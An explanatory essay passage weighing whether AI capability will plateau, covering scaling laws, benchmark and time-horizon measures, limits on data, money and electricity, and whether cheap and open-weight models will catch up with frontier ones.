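# Will AI performance plateau, or will AI agents keep taking on harder work?

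## What is being asked, and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, which now answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The models have improved fast for several years. People who follow them disagree about whether that will continue and how much it would matter to most users if it did.

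An AI assistant answers or drafts on request, while a person directs and checks each step. For example, a shop owner who wants to complain to a supplier about a late delivery asks a chatbot for a draft, changes a sentence and sends the email. An AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps toward it without a person directing them. If the shop owner asks an agent for a program to keep track of her stock, the agent writes the code, runs it, finds that the program miscounts returned goods, fixes the error, installs the program and hands it over.

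If progress flattens out, AI in 2030 may be as cheap and common as spreadsheets, with a person still in charge of each piece of work. If agents keep improving, people will increasingly set goals and judge results, and a small firm will be able to order a project that would now occupy a team for months. Agents already exist, and the dispute is about how much more they will be able to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that monitor the company's training runs and complete some research tasks alone, though people remain central to the research.

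*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes both futures. Even in its slow scenarios, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code, but it is otherwise "on par with a competent human assistant at well-scoped tasks", and people still have to step in occasionally. In its faster scenarios, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. The two futures differ in how well AI handles open-ended work, where somebody has to decide what needs doing.

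### Three claims that get run together

People who say that AI will plateau may mean that the best models will stop improving. This is a plateau in the strict sense, a lasting fall to near zero in the yearly rate at which frontier models (those among the most capable at a given date) gain capability. They may instead mean that the best models will keep improving but cheaper ones will catch up, so paying more will gain little. Or they may mean that the best models will keep improving but most work will not benefit, because most tasks, such as writing an email about a late delivery, have a ceiling, a level of capability beyond which a better model adds no value.

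None of these implies another. Suppose frontier models stop improving in 2028. Cheap models could still remain behind if the leading companies keep their best training methods secret, and a hospital might still pay for a better diagnostic model that nobody knows how to build. Or suppose frontier agents progress from week-long projects to year-long ones, and free models match each advance within a month. Then there is no plateau, and users may benefit from every advance, but the premium for the best model disappears. Frontier models could also make discoveries far beyond the abilities of cheap models, while offices sort their invoices no better than they did with models from two years earlier.

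The British scenarios support this. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the lowest score for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 3 out of 5 for market openness and "Open Frontier" scores 5. In "Open Frontier", the claims are close to being true together, because progress has slowed, freely available models have nearly closed the gap, and proprietary systems are "unnecessary for most applications".

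Progress can slow without reaching a plateau. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has separate scenarios for progress that stalls and progress that slows, and even the lowest capability score in the British exercise represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. Similarly, a cheap model can match last year's best model and still be behind this year's. If both kinds of model improve at the same pace, cheap models will always soon do what the best ones do today, but they will stay the same number of months behind.

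### How a model gets better

Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over a vast body of text. At each point, the model outputs a probability for every possible next word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the fragment that actually comes next slightly more likely. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts the text.

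In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, its developers had the model generate groups of answers, scored them by fixed rules and compared them with each other, so they didn't need labelled examples. The method suits verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

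Both stages use training compute, the arithmetic done to make the model, which the developer pays for once. Inference compute is the arithmetic the finished model does when it works on a task, and somebody pays for it every time. Using more inference compute can improve the result, because the model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and keep the one that passes the tests. Since progress can come from either training stage or from inference, weaker gains from pre-training would not by themselves establish a plateau.

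### Diminishing returns and steady progress

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers train a series of models, plot the losses and fit a curve, typically of this shape:

loss = E + A / compute^k

E is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and k are constants estimated from the data. Because k is a small fraction, cutting the loss above E by a given percentage requires a much larger percentage increase in compute, and each further cut of the same percentage requires the same percentage increase again. The formula covers only text prediction, so it doesn't directly show which jobs a model with a given loss can do.

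CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. By its extrapolation, a billion dollars would apparently raise the rate to only 80%, and a trillion to 90%. The extrapolation assumed a fixed method, but by the time CSET wrote, users had already beaten those pass rates by applying existing models more inventively.

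Such curves give the return per unit of compute. Progress per year also depends on how fast compute grows and how much more efficiently developers use it, so the curves alone don't show that progress must slow. Effective compute combines these two factors by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data.

In an invented example, a capability score rises by 5 points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. Each year, developers use four times as much compute, and better algorithms and data make each operation 2.5 times as effective, so effective compute grows tenfold.

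| Year | Effective compute (units) | Score | Units added per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 65 | 180 |

Returns diminish severely, since each point takes ten times as much additional effective compute as a point did the year before, but the score still climbs by 5 points every year. It climbs steadily only while the inputs keep growing this fast. If compute stops growing and only algorithms and data improve, the yearly gain falls to about 2 points, and if those stall too, it falls to zero. Someone who predicts a plateau therefore has to argue that the inputs will grow more slowly, or that the same proportional increase in effective compute will add fewer points, while someone who predicts steady progress has to explain who will pay for the inputs to keep growing.

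### Small models and open-weight models

The cheaper models in this dispute are of two overlapping kinds. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A small model has few enough parameters to run on one consumer graphics card, or at very low cost. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B is open-weight, but its 405 billion parameters are far too many for a consumer graphics card. GPT-5 nano is small and cheap, but OpenAI does not release its parameters. The distinction matters because the lag of open-weight models bears on whether leading companies can keep an advantage to themselves, while the lag of small models bears on how cheap a given level of capability can become.

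### Two yardsticks

Claims about progress or lag need a scale, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, so tracking a trend for longer requires combining different benchmarks.

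Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also funded it. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Every model gets a capability C, every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and the three together predict the score:

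expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that point. Epoch AI calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the benchmark WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The benchmarks' relative difficulty can be estimated because many models have results on several of them. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, at 150.

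Two sets of mathematics problems illustrate what those 20 points amount to. On a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set, they scored 1% and 25%. A 20-point gain may not always mean the same amount of progress, because the modelling assumptions set the intervals between scores. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

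METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Converting data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

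Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, first did most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded; for 21 tasks without such times the researchers made estimates. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR can fit a falling curve:

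chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and b are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/b), by the formula in METR (2026)'s note on its modelling assumptions. For an agent with h at two hours and b at 1, that is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limitations that an agent that improves at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

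A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent takes. Agents that succeed usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The comparison is also with people who are new to the work, who can be much slower than those who know it well. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

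The time horizon estimates also have statistical weaknesses. The human times leave out failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changes how fast they grow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

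A more basic limit is the choice of tasks. Nearly all of METR's original tasks are self-contained pieces of software work that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning works well under those conditions, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a workplace, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well, as Lee (2026) observed in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A long time horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do a manager's work than that it can do a programmer's.

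People hold four views about the future of AI. Some think the gains from scaling are running out and the best models will stop improving. Others think the best models will keep improving, with small and open-weight models close behind. A third group thinks the gap between them hardly matters, because most work will soon need nothing better than cheap models. A fourth expects agents to keep taking on longer and harder work. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether progress in the best models has slowed, how far small and open-weight models trail them, how often agents succeed at real jobs, and how much more a better model is worth to customers.

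## The view that scaling is running out

Scaling means training AI with ever more compute and data. People who think it is running out argue that further scaling will bring smaller gains or cost more than anyone can pay. But scaling is only one way to improve models. Their argument implies a plateau only if no other way will replace it, and the best-known critics of scaling don't claim that.

The most prominent recent statement of this view is *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. A 12-person panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, published the report on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances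 of the past five years. But it finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

None of this is a forecast that progress will stop. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Stanford HAI, which runs AI100, also publishes the AI Index, and the first finding of its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is that AI capability "is not plateauing". The panel's view and the Index's finding are compatible because the panel was describing where the gains come from and the Index how large they are.

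### Does making models larger still pay?

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, makes a sharper case than the AI100 report, but her writing is not independent support for it because she sat on the AI100 panel. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because some regulation singles out models by the compute used to train them. In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

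Part of her evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that she plotted two years of submissions to a public ranking of open-weight models and found that the trend was systematic. This is good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to quality, but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping, because the small winners are usually newer than the large losers and benefited from better data and methods. Developers can apply the same improvements to large models. To show that size no longer helps, researchers would have to train a small and a large model with the same up-to-date methods and find little difference between them.

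Hooker also argues, in Dubach's summary, that scaling laws reliably forecast a model's loss but not how well it will do at particular tasks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a similar distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The weak form of the hypothesis holds that errors fall with compute along a definite curve, which an experiment could refute. The strong form holds that new abilities will emerge as errors fall. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think no experiment could refute the strong form, since it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

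People who build the models concede much of this. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That uncertainty makes a huge training run a gamble for investors, but it gives no more reason to predict that the next run will disappoint than that it won't.

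In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, says he thinks much of the recent advance probably came from symbolic tools, meaning software that follows explicit rules, and not from larger models. He was responding to METR's result for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had reached a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours. A language model adding up a thousand invoices on its own may get a digit wrong, but if it can write a short program and have a code interpreter run it, the sum will be exact. Other software, known as a harness, can test the model's work and return any errors to it for another try.

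If Marcus is right, spending on larger models did not produce the improvement, and another trillion dollars may not produce more of it. He thinks the success of such hybrids vindicates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a real advance, and does not claim that progress has stopped. He says his well-known essay about deep learning hitting a wall was about the limits of pure scaling.

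Marcus presents his explanation as likely but does not claim to have measured it. One could test it by putting an older model into the newer harness. If the older model performed nearly as well as the new one, the tools would account for most of the improvement. But the contributions of the tools and the model are hard to separate, because a model has to be good enough to write the right program and understand the resulting errors.

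### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Pachocki's essay included evidence that neither Hooker nor the AI100 panel had when they wrote. OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It measured base models, which have only been through pre-training, so tools and harnesses did not affect the results.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next word fragment a 37% chance. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (a 40% chance), and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics had about 0.76 (47%). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

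That is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training is exhausted, at least at OpenAI. It doesn't refute what Marcus says about Mythos, which another company built, or show that size alone explains the acceleration. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures but wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether each additional unit of compute brings less improvement than it used to, which is the narrower claim that many critics of scaling make.

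The measurement is also open to doubt because the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. The blogger Zvi, who reports Ord's suggestion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is possible but unlikely.

### The supply of text

The argument from data rests mostly on comparing the supply of text with the amount used to train models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is roughly 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or word fragment). Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B, released that year, on about 15 trillion tokens, or a twentieth of that stock.

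Under a common recipe, a developer with four times the compute doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text. So if compute grows fourfold every year, the text needed doubles every year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest training run would use 240 trillion in 2028, and in 2029 it would need more text than exists. Epoch AI estimated that developers will have used the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032. The estimate of the stock could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but with demand doubling every year, three times as much text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

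One reply is that better text can substitute for more text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training methods with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in the data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. Much of the data work is cleaning and filtering, so a company can get more from the text it already has.

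Their result is less reassuring about data scarcity than it looks, because their largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute used for Llama-3.1-405B. At that scale, a developer needs only billions of tokens and can discard most of the available text, but a company that already needs nearly all of it can't be as selective.

Developers can also make new data. For example, a model can write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, a program can check them, and developers can train the next model on the correct ones. This synthetic data is most useful where a reliable check exists, because without one the model's mistakes end up in the next model's training data.

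Reinforcement learning further reduces the dependence on human text, since the model learns from scores on its own attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. That 22-point gap is slightly larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

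A shortage of text would not by itself stop progress, but it could slow reinforcement learning indirectly. Raschka describes pre-training as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as what lets the model use that knowledge. If he is right, a base model that stops improving will eventually limit what the later stages can add.

### Money

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, at $10,000 each, for about 100 days. The chips alone would have cost $250 million, and all the hardware at least a few hundred million, though OpenAI could reuse it. Companies rarely disclose what their current training runs cost, so their total investment is a better guide to how long compute can keep growing.

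Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, nearly five times what they spent in 2023. If their spending kept growing at that rate, about 70% a year, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow at some point, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

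It could slow sooner if investors lose patience. The AI100 panel found that AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". However, Entrepreneur Middle East reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion in August 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with the $720 billion, since other companies do most of the spending, the equipment lasts for years, and much of it serves ordinary cloud customers. But such fast revenue growth makes it easier to raise money for further investment.

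High costs are a persuasive reason to expect growth in compute to slow, but a much weaker reason to expect AI performance to plateau. If spending stopped growing, companies would still have the compute they had already bought, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would keep increasing what they could do. A financial crash could also cut investment and make further scaling unaffordable while larger models were still improving on schedule.

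### Electricity and local opposition

Training a GPT-4-generation model used little electricity by national standards. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review estimates that a single run used 50 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 4,500 American homes use in a year. Spread over 100 days, that is a steady draw of about 21 megawatts. AI data centres now have 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), enough for about 1,400 such runs at once.

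Further growth in compute will be difficult to power. Entrepreneur Middle East cites the International Energy Agency's forecast that electricity use by data centres of all kinds will grow from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to roughly 950 in 2030, or 14% a year. Compute can grow faster than electricity use, because new chips do more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour and companies can devote more of their data centres to AI. Still, quadrupling compute every year with only 14% more power would require enormous gains on both counts.

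Longer reasoning at inference can make up for weaker gains from training, but it faces the same limits because it needs the same chips and electricity, and needs them again for every task.

Local residents may also oppose data centres. Constantin reports that US voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. Companies can look for sites elsewhere, and Entrepreneur Middle East describes Gulf countries expanding their power grids at record speed. Local opposition is more likely to delay projects and make them more expensive than to set a fixed limit on compute.

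Past forecasts about electricity are a reason for caution. In an earlier post, Marcus cited a manuscript he was contributing to, which estimated that mastering BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, by scaling alone would take more than a quarter of all the electricity the United States used in 2022. That is around 1,000 terawatt-hours, more than the forecast for all the world's data centres in 2030. The estimate may have been sound for a fixed method, but models have since reached very high scores on the hardest part of the benchmark with a tiny fraction of that energy, because developers did not rely on scaling alone.

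### Two earlier walls

In late 2024, news organisations reported that large training runs at OpenAI and other leading companies had brought smaller improvements than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most famous advocate of scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Many observers concluded that scaling up models was over and that longer reasoning would take its place. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from that December, called it premature to conclude that model scaling was over.

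AI kept improving after the reports, with reasoning models arriving within weeks. Lee cites METR's estimates that GPT-4 could do tasks that take a programmer 4 minutes, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could do tasks that take 40 minutes.

But the reports seem to have been broadly right about pre-training. Zvi points out that OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was similar to the much later GPT-5.5's. So making the model larger did improve its predictions, but the improvement may not have been worth the price.

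Talk of a plateau revived again after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found the update modest. Marcus was among the critics who called it overhyped. Six months later, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with two to three hours for GPT-5. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end was above GPT-5's figure. During the same months, OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall steeply.

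In both cases people drew a conclusion about the whole field from a disappointing result for one method or product. We should therefore be slow to infer a plateau from the AI100 panel's remarks about scaling, particularly as the panel did not infer one. The limits it describes still deserve to be taken seriously. In 2024 developers had a substitute ready because reasoning models were already in development, but the field was lucky both times and may not be so lucky again. A disappointing model may also reflect a mistake that the next one corrects, whereas a laboratory's success will not change the stock of human text or the time it takes to build power stations.

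### A slowdown by choice

Progress could also slow because developers choose to slow it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI has since proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports. If companies held back for safety, we could not infer from the resulting plateau how much further scaling could go.

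## The view that cheap models will catch up

Cheap models could catch up with the best ones even if the best keep improving. Three MIT researchers, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), make the main argument for this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They imagine a leading developer that spends more on training every year and a follower that spends the same small sum each year.

The follower's models still improve, because computing gets cheaper and other people's research makes training more efficient. The leader benefits from both and also has a growing budget. But loss flattens as compute grows, so each increase in the leader's budget lowers its loss by less. The follower is still on a steeper part of the curve, so its loss eventually falls faster than the leader's and the gap shrinks.

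### The gap widens, then shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use a scaling law from earlier experiments:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute. The 1.7 is fixed, so the developers compete only over the first term, the reducible loss.

Both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations, which gives each a reducible loss of 0.85. Every year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Raising each growth factor to the power of −0.155 gives the share of reducible loss that remains after a year, about 81% for the follower and 66% for the leader:

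gap after t years ≈ 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

| Year | Leader's budget (follower: $1,000) | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.34 (peak) | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The leader always removes a larger percentage of its remaining loss than the follower does. But by the time its lead peaks, the leader has only about half as much loss left as the follower, so the follower starts to remove more in absolute terms. After ten years, the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as the follower and has a lead of 0.09.

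The timing depends on the exponent, which comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study by DeepMind. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives it as 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose fit to Chinchilla's data one uses. With 0.178, the gap peaks after 2.9 years. A 2020 OpenAI study found only 0.057, which would delay the peak to about nine years, but Pearce and Song trace most of the difference to that study's small models and its way of counting parameters. Even if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, the gap after ten would still be 0.06, compared with 0.09 if it kept growing.

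Measured in time, however, the follower falls almost six months further behind every year. Its year-5 model matches the one the leader had after 2.6 years, and its year-10 model matches the one the leader had after 5.2 years. The gap in loss still shrinks because the leader's later years of progress reduce loss so little.

### Which other measures converge

Few users care about loss itself. A year later, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the same three authors and two colleagues worked out which other measures of performance would converge in the same way. They assume that performance depends only on effective compute, changes smoothly and never gets worse as compute grows.

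Under those assumptions, the leader's and follower's scores always converge on any bounded measure (one with a maximum), such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. A score that keeps rising but cannot pass 100% must level off, at 100% or lower. The follower eventually reaches every amount of compute the leader ever had, so its score levels off at the same point and the gap vanishes.

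An unbounded measure, such as the length of task an agent can complete, has no maximum. It converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out erratic growth.)

The example above shows where this threshold comes from. In natural logarithms, each year adds about 2.64 to the log of the leader's compute and 1.37 to the log of the follower's, so in the long run the log of the leader's compute is about 1.93 times the log of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66. The leader would therefore stay ahead by a fixed amount on a measure that grew like log log C, and the follower could close the gap only on a measure that grew more slowly. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations raises log log C by just 0.69, and hardly any useful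 measure grows that slowly.

The same ability can be measured on a scale that has a maximum or on one that doesn't. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in step with the logarithm of compute, so the leader's advantage on it keeps growing, even though each benchmark in it has a maximum score. Similarly, a chess program's playing strength, measured against a fixed opponent, may keep rising as long as its compute does. But its win rate against human grandmasters cannot exceed 100%, and a program on a cheap phone can already beat any of them.

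Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible at each check. She can't do better than 100%, so over time she will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, so he will always get more from the leader's model.

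Neither theorem covers contests where only rank matters. If a government awards each contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader can win every time with only a tiny margin.

### The same two models, measured both ways

After ten years in the worked example, the leader's reducible loss is 0.014 and the follower's is 0.102, about seven times as high. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a model's error rate should be roughly proportional to its reducible loss. If, for illustration, an agent's chance of a mistake at each step is a tenth of its reducible loss, the follower fails at 1.02% of steps and the leader at 0.14%.

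To turn these error rates into task lengths, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use a simple formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Year | Follower, one step | Leader, one step | Follower's 50% horizon | Leader's 50% horizon |
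|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 3.34 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 16 steps | 32 steps |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 67 steps | 487 steps |

The leading model's advantage falls from 2 percentage points to less than 1 for an engineer who checks every step. But if an engineer wants the same two models to do long tasks, the advantage grows, with the leader's horizon going from twice the follower's to seven times.

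Engineers also count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts errors tenfold, which under this scaling law takes nearly 3 million times as much effective compute. The leader gains a nine about every 5.6 years and the follower about every 11, so the leader's advantage in nines grows without limit. In year 10, the follower makes about one more mistake than the leader when processing a hundred invoices, and nearly 9,000 more when processing a million.

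Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and had the model add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more steps. Their formula is too simple because it assumes a constant error rate. The models made more mistakes as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made further ones more likely. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this problem.

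METR's time horizon also appears to diverge. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, far faster than log log C. But they studied only two families, inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and saw some levelling off among the largest models. They suggest the levelling off may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which puts the largest at a disadvantage.

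### Human text and reinforcement learning

The convergence argument assumes that both developers train models to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson point out that a small difference in average loss can go with a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up very little of what people write, for instance, so a model that has learned to add may predict text only slightly better overall than one that hasn't. By their formula, the models in the example also remain easy to tell apart. An ideal judge who accepts a 5% risk of error would need about 13 tokens of text to tell which model predicts better when the gap between them is largest, and about 30 after ten years.

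They are less sure about reinforcement learning, because it can teach a model skills that human text doesn't contain. They also doubt that convergence holds in competitive settings, where a stronger player can seek out situations its opponent has never met.

Reinforcement learning seems to have a ceiling for any given base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. A power law fitted to most of one long run predicted that performance would reach 100%, but performance levelled off near 65%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that better base models have higher ceilings and that pre-training loss strongly predicts performance after reinforcement learning. If so, two base models with nearly the same loss should have nearly the same ceiling, which supports the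 case for convergence. However, the paper could estimate the ceilings themselves only for tiny models with 20 million parameters.

It is also unclear when the ceiling starts to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both fitted the measured range very well. The theorems imply that the follower catches up if progress follows the S-shaped curve, but falls steadily further behind if it follows the straight line. A percentage score cannot follow a straight line forever, but most training runs are too small to reach the point where the two diverge.

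### Who benefits from better algorithms

The follower in the example gets the same 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms as the leader. That figure comes from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers with little compute gained far less.

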